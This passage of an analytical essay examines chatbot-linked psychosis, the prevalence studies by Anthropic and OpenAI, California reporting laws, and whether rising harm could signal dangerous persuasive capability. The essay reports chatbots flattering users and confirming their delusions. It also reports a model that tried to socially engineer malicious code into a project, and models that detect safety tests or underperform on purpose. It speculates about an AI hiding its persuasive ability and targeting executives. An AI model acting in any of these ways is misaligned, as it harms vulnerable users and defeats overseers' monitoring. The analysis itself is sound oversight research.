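Better evidence against GPT-4o comes from tests that give different models the same conversation. Bergson and colleagues cite simulations in which GPT-4o did particularly badly in long conversations, while the later GPT-5.2 Instant was more likely to challenge a delusional premise. Moore and colleagues found that GPT-5 still flattered users and joined in their delusions, though they had too little data to compare it with GPT-4o.

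Some users also became unusually attached to GPT-4o. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 and removed the older model from ChatGPT, many users protested, some under the slogan #keep4o. Some said they had lost a friend or a partner. OpenAI restored the model for paying customers within days. It removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again in February 2026, and users campaigned against that decision too. By OpenAI's count, only about 0.1% of users still chose the model each day by then, but because ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, that is several hundred thousand people.

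Nothing suggests that GPT-4o was trying to recruit defenders, and some campaigners simply preferred its writing. But it still gained public advocates by being warm and agreeable, without needing to persuade them by argument. Most of these people were presumably not psychotic. In the chat logs, though, the fear that a company would erase "their" chatbot came up repeatedly, and one man wanted to kill employees of the company he believed had killed his AI girlfriend.

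### Cause or coincidence?

Some chatbot users would develop psychosis even if chatbots were harmless. By a typical estimate, about 25 people in 100,000 develop a psychotic disorder for the first time each year. At that rate, some 200,000 of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users would develop one each year, or nearly 4,000 a week.

Many chatbot users who have a first episode of psychosis would probably tell the chatbot about it. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* notes that people in a first episode often use search engines to ask about their strange experiences, and that chatbots can replace search engines for this. If one in ten did so, there would be 20,000 cases a year that looked like AI psychosis but weren't caused by a chatbot. That is far more than doctors and journalists have described, so the number of reported cases can't establish that chatbots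 are to blame.

Delusions also tend to involve the technology of their time. Moore and colleagues mention a 1919 account of patients who believed that an "influencing machine" controlled them, in some cases through invisible wires attached to the bed. *AI psychosis is not a new threat* describes later patients who believed they were receiving secret messages from the radio, then television and then websites. In the Vanderbilt records, 28 patients had delusions about AI without any recorded chatbot use, as many as had psychosis that a chatbot made worse.

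But a chatbot, unlike a radio, can reply when someone asks whether it is speaking to them personally, and the logs contain many replies that confirm such beliefs. If a friend of Ms. A's had written those replies, few people would doubt that the friend had made things worse. The logs are therefore fairly strong evidence that chatbots worsen some episodes, but weaker evidence that the same people would have stayed well without a chatbot.

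Population statistics may not settle this soon. A region with a million people would normally have about 250 new cases of psychosis a year, and chance alone typically moves that number up or down by about 16. Alexander's strict estimate, one case per 100,000 people a year, would add only 10, even if every case were real and due to a chatbot. An effect that small could ruin thousands of lives worldwide without showing up in any one region's figures.

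Existing research does not resolve it either. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how patients use chatbots, concludes that the evidence so far can suggest mechanisms but not establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* found only seven articles focused on AI psychosis. Six were conceptual, and the seventh tested chatbots on simulated users.

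Chatbots have probably worsened psychosis in a number of people who were already ill or becoming ill. They may also have brought on a much smaller number of episodes that would otherwise have come later or not at all. The evidence for these episodes consists of individual histories like Allyson's, in which an undetected vulnerability is hard to rule out.

### Are the most susceptible people affected first?

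Most known cases involve people with a vulnerability that someone could have recognized in advance, as the ordering claim predicts. In Alexander's survey, 19 of the 60 people already had a psychotic illness. If about 3% of the population has one, people with such an illness were around 15 times as likely as everyone else to become a case. In the threshold model, that would mean their average threshold is about 0.7 standard deviations lower, close to the 0.8 estimated for people with dementia from the staged phone scam. Some of the 19 would have relapsed without a chatbot, so the true gap may be smaller, though it may be much larger for someone whose first episode is just beginning.

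However, the result is partly true by definition, because psychosis mostly affects people who are prone to it, whatever the trigger. To support the broader claim that the most susceptible users are persuaded first, the same people would also have to be the first a chatbot could talk out of their savings or into a political cause, and none of these studies tests that.

There are hints that different people are susceptible to different effects. The Vanderbilt patients were mostly young men, although the psychotic patients who used chatbots harmlessly were even more often male. The people one forum commenter had seen fall in love with chatbots were mostly older and female. Moore and colleagues noticed a similar division in their logs between users who pursued fantastic discoveries with a chatbot and those who pursued a romance with it.

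Vulnerability can also be brief. Ms. A's medical record would have marked her as somewhat at risk for years, but it could not have shown which week she would be in danger.

The threshold model predicts that as chatbots become more persuasive, a growing share of victims will come from outside the vulnerable group. Neither the Vanderbilt study nor the survey measures whether this is happening. GPT-4o, which some users were talking to as they developed psychosis, could already change ordinary people's political attitudes in experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues.

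## What could be monitored, and what do current data show?

Nobody keeps a complete count of people harmed by chatbots. Finding out whether such harm is rising means using records that companies, hospitals and fraud agencies keep mostly for other purposes, and each kind of record leaves out different people.

| Source | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' conversation logs | What millions of users and the chatbot wrote, within days | What happened to the user afterward |
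| Clinical records | Diagnoses, medication and earlier illness | People who never see a doctor, and chatbot use that nobody writes down |
| Fraud complaints | Money lost and how the scammer made contact | Most victims, and often whether the scammer used AI |
| Incident databases | New kinds of harm | Cases that never became public, and how many users came to no harm |
| Support groups | Detailed histories, sometimes with full chat logs | People who still believe what the chatbot told them |
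| Long-term user panels | Changes in the same people over months | Very rare reactions, and people too ill to take part |

Conversation logs are the richest source, but only if someone searches them for the relevant signs. In early 2025, ChatGPT was offering to help some users talk to spirits or plan a suicide. According to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, OpenAI did not see how many such conversations there were. Its investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, and were not yet searching for distress. Some early evidence came from users' emails to executives.

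Human reviewers can read only a tiny part of the logs. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a very small group that could not keep up with the disturbing material among millions of messages. AI models can read far more, and OpenAI reports that AI judges reviewing millions of conversations found some problems that users did not seem to notice. This is useful for detecting delusions, because someone who believes a chatbot's flattery has no reason to complain about it.

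Records from outside the chat show the consequences better than chat logs do, but they show less of the cause. The Vanderbilt researchers knew their patients' diagnoses, but could find a case only if someone had mentioned the chatbot. Few fraud victims complain to the authorities, and those who do may not know whether a person or a program wrote to them. In the experiment by Gressel and colleagues, the volunteers believed that both of their texting partners were human.

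Support groups and incident databases are more useful for spotting a new kind of harm than for measuring it. A jump in entries may only mean that journalists have become interested in the subject.

A panel that follows the same people for months could show who changes. The article on OpenAI's response describes an early study by MIT Media Lab and OpenAI that produced troubling findings about heavy users. Researchers suggested reminding people in very long sessions to take a break. Some people at OpenAI thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough, and the company adopted the idea only months later, after reports of severe effects on users.

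Detecting a rise in severe reactions would require a very large panel. If one person in 10,000 develops AI psychosis each year, as Alexander's survey suggested, researchers would need to sample about 235,000 people each year to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling. A panel made up only of people with a psychotic illness would need about 22,000, because the survey implies a rate of about one in 940 for them. Panels are more practical for studying common outcomes, such as growing dependence on a chatbot or loss of contact with friends.

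### Anthropic's study of Claude conversations

Anthropic has published an unusually large study of conversations with its chatbot, Claude. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analyzed 1.5 million conversations from Claude's consumer service between December 12 and 19, 2025. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's view of reality, or in which users handed over their moral judgments or important personal decisions to Claude. They describe these conversations as having "disempowerment potential" because a transcript seldom shows what the user went on to believe or do.

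A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for each kind of potential. It also rated four conditions that might make harm more likely: vulnerability, emotional attachment to Claude, dependence on it, and treating it as an authority. The software then grouped similar conversations and summarized each group without quoting anyone. This let the researchers study patterns without looking at users' chats, and they viewed no user's data without permission.

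| What the models found | Share of conversations | Roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Severe vulnerability | 0.3% | 1 in 300 |
| Severe potential to distort the user's view of reality | 0.076% | 1 in 1,300 |
| Signs that the user had adopted a distorted view of reality | 0.048% | 1 in 2,100 |
| Signs that the user had acted against their own values | 0.018% | 1 in 5,600 |

For a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, the rate in the second row would mean about 76,000 severe conversations a day. Not all of them would involve delusions, because a conversation also counted as severe if Claude supplied fabricated information.

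Outright fabrication was rare in practice. Sycophancy was the most common problem in conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. In one group of severe cases, Claude treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof that someone was stalking the user, with replies such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN." Users usually asked for this kind of validation and built on it, and most of the conversations became more extreme as they went on.

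In about 50 cases that the software grouped together, users adopted beliefs of this kind, and many appeared to act on them, for example by ending relationships or sending confrontational messages. Most of these users kept their beliefs, so a system that relied on users' complaints would have missed their cases.

The potential for harm rose with the user's vulnerability. Where that potential was at least moderate, signs of actual harm also became more common as vulnerability increased. This fits the claim that persuasive AI capability would first show up among the most susceptible users, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because the same model rated both vulnerability and harm from the same transcript. For example, a user's statement that secret agents are following them may raise the ratings for both vulnerability and distorted reality.

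The subject of the conversation could also explain some of the link, because people in a crisis probably talk to Claude more about their relationships than about software. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of harm, compared with less than 1% of those on software development.

Signs of actual harm were more strongly associated with attachment to Claude and with treating it as an authority than with vulnerability. Only about a quarter of the conversations with moderate or severe dependence involved users whose human support had collapsed. A healthy, sociable person who calls Claude "Master" and asks it for permission might therefore be at greater risk than someone in a crisis who uses it as a search engine.

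The ratings are approximate. More than 95% were within one level of a human's rating, but that is an easy test on a four-level scale. A model that always answered "mild" would fail it only when the human chose "severe." The first screening also missed a little over 10% of the conversations with moderate or severe ratings.

Sharma and colleagues analyzed each conversation separately, so they could not see whether one user was having the same conversation repeatedly. They also expect the rates to differ between companies, because their chatbots behave differently and attract different people.

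### A rise with no clear cause

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for a limited time, so the researchers could not measure a trend in them. The company keeps conversations longer when users rate them with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, so the researchers sampled more than 500,000 of these from late 2024 to late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for harm rose over the period, most sharply after May 2025. Vulnerability also rose substantially.

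Anthropic released two new models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, at about that time. The rise continued gradually over several months, whereas a change in the models alone should have produced a sudden step. Before that gradual pattern was clear, someone watching for dangerous persuasion might reasonably have taken the rise as a warning about the new models.

A shift in what people talked about can't fully explain it either. Conversations about high-risk subjects became more common, but the share with potential for harm also grew within those subjects. Sharma and colleagues doubt that people's lives suddenly became harder, since vulnerability in the population should not follow such a clear trend. Users may have grown more comfortable telling Claude about their problems.

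The people who gave ratings may also have changed, possibly because the models improved. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations in a month, of which 20 are harmful and 600 are complaints about simple failures such as broken code. The next model writes better code, so the complaints fall to 100 while everything else stays the same. Users then rate 500 conversations, and the harmful share doubles from 2% to 4% even though the number of harmful conversations hasn't changed.

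The rise is therefore an ambiguous warning signal. The model may have become more persuasive or more flattering, or users may have confided more in a model that treated them as it did before. Only the first would be a rise in persuasive capability. The study's measures also diverged toward the end of the period, when signs of actual harm fell but the potential for harm did not. Anthropic published the results in January 2026, about seven months after the sharpest increase, which would be a long delay for a warning system.

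Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to potentially harmful conversations, including those in which they seemed to have adopted a distorted view of reality. They did so much less often when they had acted against their own values, probably because many regretted it. Training a model on such ratings could therefore cause the problem that Williams and colleagues found with simulated users.

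### OpenAI's estimates

In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates of how many ChatGPT users showed signs of serious distress in a given week. The percentages in the table come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The numbers of people are based on 800 million weekly users, a figure from OpenAI's chief executive that Raicu cites alongside the percentages in *About chatbot psychosis*.

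| Sign | Share of weekly users | Number of people | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% (including implicit signs and suicidal thoughts) |
| Possibly heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

Some people belong in more than one row, so the numbers can't be added together. The numbers also don't show whether ChatGPT caused the symptoms. About 3% of people have a psychotic illness at some point. If the same is true of ChatGPT's users, 0.07% of users is equal to only about one in 43 of those who ever have such an illness. Many of the 560,000 might have had the same symptoms without using ChatGPT.

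OpenAI's estimates also cannot be compared directly with Anthropic's, because OpenAI counted users in a week while Anthropic counted conversations. OpenAI's figure for psychosis describes what users wrote, but Anthropic's figure for distorted reality depends mainly on what Claude replied.

OpenAI warns that the signs are so rare that small changes in measurement can greatly affect the results. Suppose 0.02% of users are psychotic or manic, and the software detects 90% of them but also wrongly flags one in 2,000 other users. It would flag about 0.07% of users, roughly three-quarters of them wrongly. If engineers then halved the number of false alarms, the estimate would drop by more than a third without any change in users' health. OpenAI did not publish its actual error rates with the estimates, and it says later measurements may not be comparable.

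The company released the figures to explain changes to its default model, GPT-5. More than 170 clinicians had helped by writing model answers and rating ChatGPT's replies, among other tasks. OpenAI estimates that, in real use, the update produced 65% fewer undesirable replies than the August version of GPT-5 in difficult conversations about psychosis and mania, 65% fewer in those about suicide and self-harm, and about 80% fewer in those about emotional reliance. The company also expanded access to crisis hotlines, moved some sensitive conversations to safer models and added reminders to take breaks.

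Clinicians found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable replies from the new model than from GPT-4o, depending on the subject. They reached the same verdict on a reply only 71% to 77% of the time. In deliberately difficult mental health conversations, OpenAI's automated test rated 92% of the new model's replies acceptable, up from 27% for the earlier GPT-5.

Many users who show signs of distress were already distressed when they arrived, so a safer model can reduce harm without reducing the number of these users. It would therefore help to publish both how many users show these signs and how often the chatbot responds badly. OpenAI later reported that safe responses in suicide and self-harm cases improved by 39% when GPT-5.5 Instant, by then ChatGPT's default model, had safety-related context from earlier conversations. That result comes from tests and does not show whether the share of users in distress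 has changed since 2025.

OpenAI released its first report on teen use in October 2026. Chakarian (2026), in *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents*, covers that report and a separate finding that the company's alerts to parents had failed. In *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for teens*, Common Sense Media asks how often these alerts fail, how long they take to arrive and how well OpenAI detects teenagers who lie about their age. Without such numbers, a fall in alerts could mean either that fewer teenagers are in danger or that the system is missing more of them.

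### What the law will require

Companies choose what to publish in studies like these and can stop at any time. California has made some reporting compulsory through *Senate Bill No. 243* (California Legislature, 2025), which covers "companion chatbots." The bill defines these as systems that respond in a humanlike way, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over many conversations. According to *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026), this definition probably covers some general-purpose chatbots too.

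The law took effect on January 1, 2026, but as of December 2026 it has produced no data. From July 1, 2027, companies must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many times their chatbots referred someone to a crisis service in the previous calendar year, and how they detect and respond to suicidal thoughts. The office will post data from the reports online.

In a message reproduced in a California Legislature analysis, Governor Gavin Newsom said the reporting would help policymakers understand how companion chatbots might affect mental health. The count of referrals will help only a little. It covers suicide and self-harm, so a user who believes they are a prophet will not appear in it unless they also mention harming themselves. It also does not distinguish 50 referrals to one person from one referral each to 50 people. Companies do not have to report how many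 users they have, so an outsider may be unable to tell whether a rise in referrals reflects a worsening problem or just more users.

Newsom signed a second law on September 10, 2026, which adds duties for chatbots that children use. The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), creates several new sources of information.

| Date | Requirement |
|---|---|
| July 1, 2027 | Companies must assess the risks to children before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot, and give outsiders a way to report incidents to them |
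| January 1, 2028 | The state's attorney general must set up a system for public complaints about companion chatbots |
| January 1, 2029 | Companies with at least $500 million in yearly revenue must have had an independent child safety audit, with another every two years |

The risk assessments should be useful because they happen each time a chatbot changes substantially, which could help link changes in harm to changes in the product. But the law does not require companies to publish them in full. Companies need to post only a high-level summary of each audit, and any full audit report that the attorney general obtains is confidential.

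An earlier draft of the law would have given qualified researchers access to anonymized, combined audit data and required the attorney general to publish a report every year, according to a California Legislature analysis. The law that passed includes neither provision.

Investigations may reveal some information that reporting laws do not. The Associated Press's *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (2026) reports that several American states had subpoenaed OpenAI by June over user safety. Evidence from such investigations usually becomes public late, if at all, and mostly concerns harm that people already suspect.

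### The privacy cost

To find vulnerable users, a company has to infer very private things about them. For example, if a woman asks a chatbot about lithium doses, software could guess from that question and a few others that she has bipolar disorder, even though she hasn't told the company and might not have told her employer or family.

A program that identifies lonely, confused or grieving people so that a company can protect them would also give a scammer a list of targets. Suppose that pursuing someone who never pays costs $1 and each success brings in $100. By Herley's formula, the scammer breaks even if just under 1% of targets pay. If one in 1,000 ordinary users would pay, the scam loses money. If one in 20 people on a stolen list of vulnerable users would pay, it makes about $4 for every name on the list.

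A company could misuse its own list of vulnerable users without anyone stealing it. To keep subscribers, it could use their vulnerability scores to decide who gets an affectionate message when they try to cancel. The employees who built the software to protect people may have left by then, and the new owners may see it as a marketing tool.

Mistakes are another drawback. In the example with 0.02% of users in a psychotic or manic state, about three-quarters of the flags were wrong. These errors do little harm if the company only wants a count, because it can estimate the error rate and correct for it. They matter much more if a flag leads someone to read a person's conversations or contact their parents. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* says that when the company detects a user planning to harm others, it sends the conversation to human reviewers, who can ban the account.

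People who know that a company is watching for signs of illness may stop mentioning them. Some would then get no help, and the data would become less accurate. If half of the users with suicidal thoughts stopped writing about them, the published rate would fall by about half, and the chatbot would seem to have become safer.

### Can companies count people without identifying them?

The most direct reply to the privacy objection is for companies to publish only totals, such as the share of conversations that show severe vulnerability. California's Senate Bill 243 takes this approach by forbidding companies to include identifiers or personal information about users in their reports. Anthropic's study shows that a company can also get fairly detailed findings from AI-written summaries.

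However, a company that publishes only totals could still keep results for individual users, because the software has to read each conversation and the company could easily save the result beside the user's name. The protection is much stronger if the software adds each result to a weekly count and then deletes the individual result. The company could then keep the counts for years after deleting the chats, which would also solve the problem that forced Anthropic to use rated conversations.

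Small totals can still expose people. If a company reports that one user in a town of 800 people showed signs of psychosis, the neighbors may guess who it was. To prevent this, the company can leave out small groups or add a small random number to every total. Adding or subtracting 10 makes no practical difference to an estimate of 560,000, but it can hide whether a person is in a group of six.

Because of this protection, nobody can follow individuals. Nobody can tell from a count whether the same 1,000 people were in distress every week or a different 1,000 each time, or whether they recovered, and nobody can use it to help them.

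Another reply is that companies already make sensitive inferences, so counting the results adds little further intrusion. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), for example, describes a system that estimates whether a user is under 18 and automatically changes the service if so. Exploitation doesn't require special software either. In experiments by Jiang and colleagues, ordinary models used a customer's money troubles against them after reading a single message. This reply has some force, but a permanent, searchable record of everyone's weaknesses is more dangerous than a model that notices a weakness during one conversation.

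Laws can restrict what companies do with the information. California's new law for children bars companies from selling personal information they gather through a companion chatbot, or from using what a child says in a chat to target ads at that child. It does allow ads based on products the child shows interest in during a session. These rules don't protect adults, such as a lonely 70-year-old whose chatbot infers that she was recently widowed.

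A company can also protect vulnerable people without identifying them, by protecting everyone. The same law lets companies skip age checks if they apply the child protections to all users, including limits on flattery and on claims that the chatbot is conscious. Adults might accept those two rules, but probably not the default limit of two hours a day. Protecting everyone may reduce harm, but it provides no information about who was at risk.

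To study the questions that totals can't answer, researchers could recruit volunteers for a long-term panel. The volunteers would share their chat logs, answer questions about their lives and let researchers consult their medical records. Researchers could then see whether a change in a person's conversations came before or after a change in their health. But some of the people the panel would most need are unlikely to volunteer because they suspect that someone is spying on them.

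## Would rising harm among vulnerable users warn of dangerous capability?

Suppose a company does this monitoring and finds that cases of AI psychosis among its users have doubled in a year. The increase would be a useful warning only if the chatbot had caused it by becoming more persuasive, the same persuasive power could later endanger other people, and there was still time to act. People with recognizable vulnerabilities seem to be harmed at higher rates, but there is much less evidence that harm to them rises and falls with persuasive power.

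### How much a rise should change our minds

A rise in harm is evidence of greater capability only if it is likelier when capability has grown than when it hasn't. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, shows how much the difference matters:

P(G | R) = P(R | G) × P(G) / [P(R | G) × P(G) + P(R | not G) × P(not G)]

G means that persuasive capability has grown substantially, and R means that harm has doubled. P(G) is the probability of growth before anyone looks at the harm data, and P(G | R) is the probability after they see a doubling.

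The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose there is a 10% chance that capability has grown substantially. If it has, there is a 60% chance that harm doubles, and if it hasn't, there is still a 30% chance. After a doubling, the probability that capability has grown is

(0.6 × 0.1) / (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9) = 0.06 / 0.33 ≈ 18%

In an example with 100 chatbots, ten have become much more persuasive. Harm among vulnerable users doubles for six of those ten and for 27 of the other 90. So 27 of the 33 chatbots with doubled harm are no more persuasive than before.

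A signal that seldom appears without growth in capability is much more informative, even if it misses more of the dangerous chatbots.

| Chance of the signal if capability has grown | Chance of the signal if it has not | Probability of growth after the signal | Probability of growth if the signal does not appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30% | 18% | 6% |
| 40% | 5% | 47% | 7% |

Neither signal is very reassuring when it fails to appear, since the probability falls only from 10% to 6% or 7%.

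Several weak signals could together provide stronger evidence. Using the chances in the table's first row, the probability would reach 31% if two independent data sources each showed a doubling. But hospital notes and complaints to companies are not independent, because both tend to increase after heavy news coverage.

A measure that would prevent a $100 million loss is worth up to $10 million if the probability of the loss is 10%, and up to $18 million if it is 18%. The rise from 10% to 18% therefore changes the decision only for measures that cost between $10 million and $18 million. A company should take cheaper measures, such as a persuasion experiment, without waiting for harm to rise.

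### False alarms

The 30% chance that harm would double without growth in capability may be too low. ChatGPT's weekly users went from about 400 million to 800 million during 2025, which alone would be enough to double the number of cases. If harm were 60% likely to double whether or not capability had grown, a doubling would leave the probability of capability growth at 10%.

Companies can correct for a growing number of users by counting cases per million users. Correcting for longer sessions is harder. If people talk to a chatbot for four times as many hours, and each conversation builds on the last, harm could rise more than fourfold.

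A more sycophantic model can also do more harm without being better at changing minds, as OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o showed. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* describes tests in which chatbots were more likely to reinforce a delusion when the simulated user only hinted at it than when the user stated it openly. An update that made a model slightly worse at noticing hints could therefore also increase harm.

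Press coverage can make harm appear to surge. Hudon (2026), in *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, collected 71 news articles about 36 cases in which someone's mental health deteriorated around the time they used a chatbot. The search went back to November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, but every article dated from the four months between September 16, 2025 and January 19, 2026. Hudon looked only at the first 100 results of each search, which may have favored recent stories.

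News stories also give a distorted picture of the harm. Of the 61 articles that Hudon could classify by severity, 35 were about a suicide. These figures count articles, so a death that ten newspapers covered would count ten times. Only one of the 61 relied on police or medical documents.

Attention can also increase the number of cases that hospitals record. *Manipulating minds*, a report by Treyger, Matveyenko and Ayer for the American research institute RAND, recommends that doctors ask patients about recent or heavy chatbot use. This is sensible advice, but if doctors asked one patient in five this year and two in five next year, recorded cases would roughly double even if the true number had not changed.

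These alternatives are easy to overlook. Anthropic could not identify the cause of the rise in potentially harmful conversations with Claude. But Tangermann's *New Study Examines How Often AI Psychosis Actually Happens* called the problem "a growing trend," which many readers would probably take to mean that chatbots were becoming more dangerous.

### Silence

Reported harm can also stay flat or fall while capability grows, partly because companies add safeguards for vulnerable users. OpenAI estimated that a single update cut undesirable replies in conversations about psychosis and mania by 65%. If a new model were persuasive enough to triple the number of cases, but its safeguards prevented 65% of them, cases would rise by only 5%.

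Those safeguards would do little to protect a healthy person if the same model were talking them into a bad investment. Companies should still protect vulnerable users, but better protection makes harm figures for those users a less reliable measure of the danger to everyone else.

Much harm also goes unreported. Psychiatric Times (2025) published an overview of chatbot harm in August that was "necessarily anecdotal," because nobody had monitored such harm systematically. UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* quotes a clinician who says patients sometimes worry about being judged for what they discuss with AI. Underreporting would not hide a trend if the share of cases reported stayed constant, since a doubling of cases would still double the reports. But if patients became more ashamed, or a company made complaints harder to file, reports could fall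 while harm rose.

Some influence produces no victims to count. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin) reports a randomized trial in which 50 professional analysts each used an AI agent to study a dataset and write a policy recommendation. The agent was Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026). At four points in the analysis, a coin flip decided which of two defensible options the agent would favor. The agent made the best honest case for that option, and the analysts did not know it had been chosen at random.

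The analysts went with the agent's choice 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. When they later explained their decisions, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. The agent harmed nobody, because both options were reasonable. But if an agent like this consistently favored one side of a policy debate, complaints and hospital records would not reveal it.

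An AI system might also hide its ability. If it expected its developer to restrict a very persuasive model, it could avoid persuading anyone until it had a good reason to. It could still flatter users as much as older models do, so its harm figures would look normal. There is some evidence, though not about persuasion, that models can behave differently when it matters for safety. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI safety* carries a report that OpenAI's newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers, and Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #194* that GPT-6 Astra underperforms on safety research tasks.

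### Victims with no known risk factors

A better signal might be a growing share of victims with no known risk factor, among users whose exposure has not changed. In the threshold model, that share rises as a chatbot becomes more persuasive but stays the same when more people use it. The Vanderbilt researchers already sorted their cases in a way that would reveal this, as a growing share of cases in which a chatbot acts as what *Characterizing the spiral*, a review, calls a "catalyst" for new psychosis.

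However, such cases made up only 11% of the 28 that the Vanderbilt study found in more than three years. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that share, researchers would need about 180 cases of all kinds before the change and another 180 after it.

The share also depends on how thoroughly anyone looks for risk factors. If 80 of 100 victims have a risk factor, a doctor with full medical records who identifies 90% of those 80 would list 28 of the 100 as having none. A journalist who identifies 60% would list 52. Accounts of the RAND report differ in a similar way. Its own summary, *Manipulating Minds*, says that most people affected had earlier mental health conditions or delusions, while Kiplinger's *A Scary Emerging AI Threat* says that about half of the 49 documented cases involved earlier mental health conditions.

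Safeguards can also raise the share of victims who have no known risk factor. If 90 of 100 victims are vulnerable, and new safeguards prevent two-thirds of those 90 cases, 30 vulnerable victims and 10 others remain. The share with no known risk factor rises from 10% to 25%, although nobody is in more danger than before. The rate of harm among people with no known risk factor is therefore a safer measure to track than their share of the victims.

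Keeping exposure constant is difficult. Olisaeloka and colleagues point out that psychiatric vulnerability may lead people to use chatbots heavily. A more persuasive chatbot might also keep people talking longer, and comparing only users with equal hours would then remove part of the effect researchers were looking for.

A company could avoid most of these problems by giving a new model to a random half of its users first. The two halves would have the same mix of vulnerable people, and any extra hours of use would count as an effect of the model. If one in 100,000 users with no known risk factor develops full psychosis each year, as Alexander's strict estimate suggests, the company would need to follow about 2.4 million such users in each group for a year to detect a doubling of that rate, or 28 million for a month. The largest chatbots have enough users, but their owners would still need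 a reliable way to find the cases.

The comparison would show whether the new model caused more harm, but not whether the cause was greater skill or more flattery. The 5% chance of a false alarm in the earlier example is therefore optimistic for this signal. If the chance were 15%, the signal would raise the probability of growth in capability from 10% to 23%, not 47%.

### How drug regulators use reports

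Drug regulators face a similar problem. A trial with 3,000 patients will probably miss a side effect that affects one in 10,000, so regulators keep collecting reports from doctors and patients after a drug goes on sale. They treat these reports as reasons to suspect a side effect, and controlled studies can then test the suspicion. Hudon sees a similar early role for news stories about chatbots, since people often discover severe or unusual side effects outside formal trials.

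Regulators can partly correct for a drug's popularity by comparing the kinds of reports it attracts. The same method would work for chatbots. Suppose 40 of 200 complaints about one chatbot (20%) mention delusions, compared with 50 of 1,000 complaints about its rivals (5%). The ratio between those percentages is four. If the first chatbot doubled its users and nothing else changed, complaints of every kind would double and the ratio would stay the same. A famous lawsuit about delusions could still distort the ratio.

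A controlled study is much better evidence than the harm reports that prompt it. Suppose a study has an 80% chance of a positive result if capability has grown and a 5% chance if it hasn't. If a doubling of harm has already raised the probability of growth to 18%, a positive result would raise it to 78%, and a negative one would lower it to about 4%. Without the doubling, a positive result would still have raised the probability to 64%, so the harm reports add fairly little if a company is going to run the study anyway.

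The comparison with drugs is flawed in several ways. A company may replace a chatbot before researchers finish studying it, whereas a pill's ingredients stay the same. Drug trials routinely record side effects, but the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care* cites a review in which only two of many mental health chatbot trials explicitly monitored harmful events. More recent studies have begun to do so.

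The most important difference is that reports of liver damage warn regulators that a drug damages livers, whereas reports of delusions are supposed to reveal something other than delusions, such as a chatbot's power to swing an election or win over a government minister. Controlled studies could establish that a chatbot causes delusions without showing whether it has that kind of power.

### Would a dangerous persuader choose other targets?

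An AI system seeking power, or a person using one, would choose targets partly for what they control. Suppose it has a 50% chance of persuading a lonely user to hand over $1,000, and a one in 1,000 chance of persuading an executive to misuse $10 billion. The first attempt is worth $500 on average and the second $10 million.

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* applies this reasoning to the heads of AI companies. It argues that they are unusually easy to persuade on this subject because their careers select for people who expect AI to turn out well and because people are biased toward what they helped create. An AI that won over one of them could hide spyware in code that much of the world runs and reach nearly a billion people through the company's chatbot.

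The essay supports this with sketches of executives' personalities, not evidence that anyone has manipulated them. Executives also have colleagues, boards and rivals who might notice a strange decision, and having someone to consult seems to protect people from some scams. But this protection may be weaker against an AI with broad access. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* suggests that such an AI could also influence a leader's close allies, constituents and social media feed, so that the people the leader consulted would already agree with the AI.

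People are already using AI to reach targets with valuable access. The UK AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) cites reports of state-linked groups using AI to build false identities and get hired as IT workers at Western companies. It also describes an incident in the institute's own testing in which a model attempting a cybersecurity challenge used social engineering to try to get an open-source project's maintainer to accept malicious code. The maintainer was a useful target because they could approve the code, whether or not they were lonely or ill.

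In the RAND report, Treyger and colleagues consider this problem for AI psychosis. They examine three kinds of scenario: ordinary chatbots that reinforce delusions by accident, adversaries that use chatbots as a weapon, and an advanced AI that acts against its developers' intentions. They expect the accidental kind to remain limited in scale and do not expect its victims to be concentrated among people who could affect national security. They are more worried about deliberate attacks on particular people or groups whose impaired judgment could do serious damage.

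According to Kiplinger, an adversary attempting such an attack could create hundreds of fake websites for AI models to learn from, in the hope of making the models more likely to encourage delusions. The adversary could also hack a target's device and install an altered chatbot. In one hypothetical example, the target comes to believe that a chatbot is sentient and that they must listen to it. RAND considers attacks on senior officials or people close to them much more likely than an attempt to cause mass delusion.

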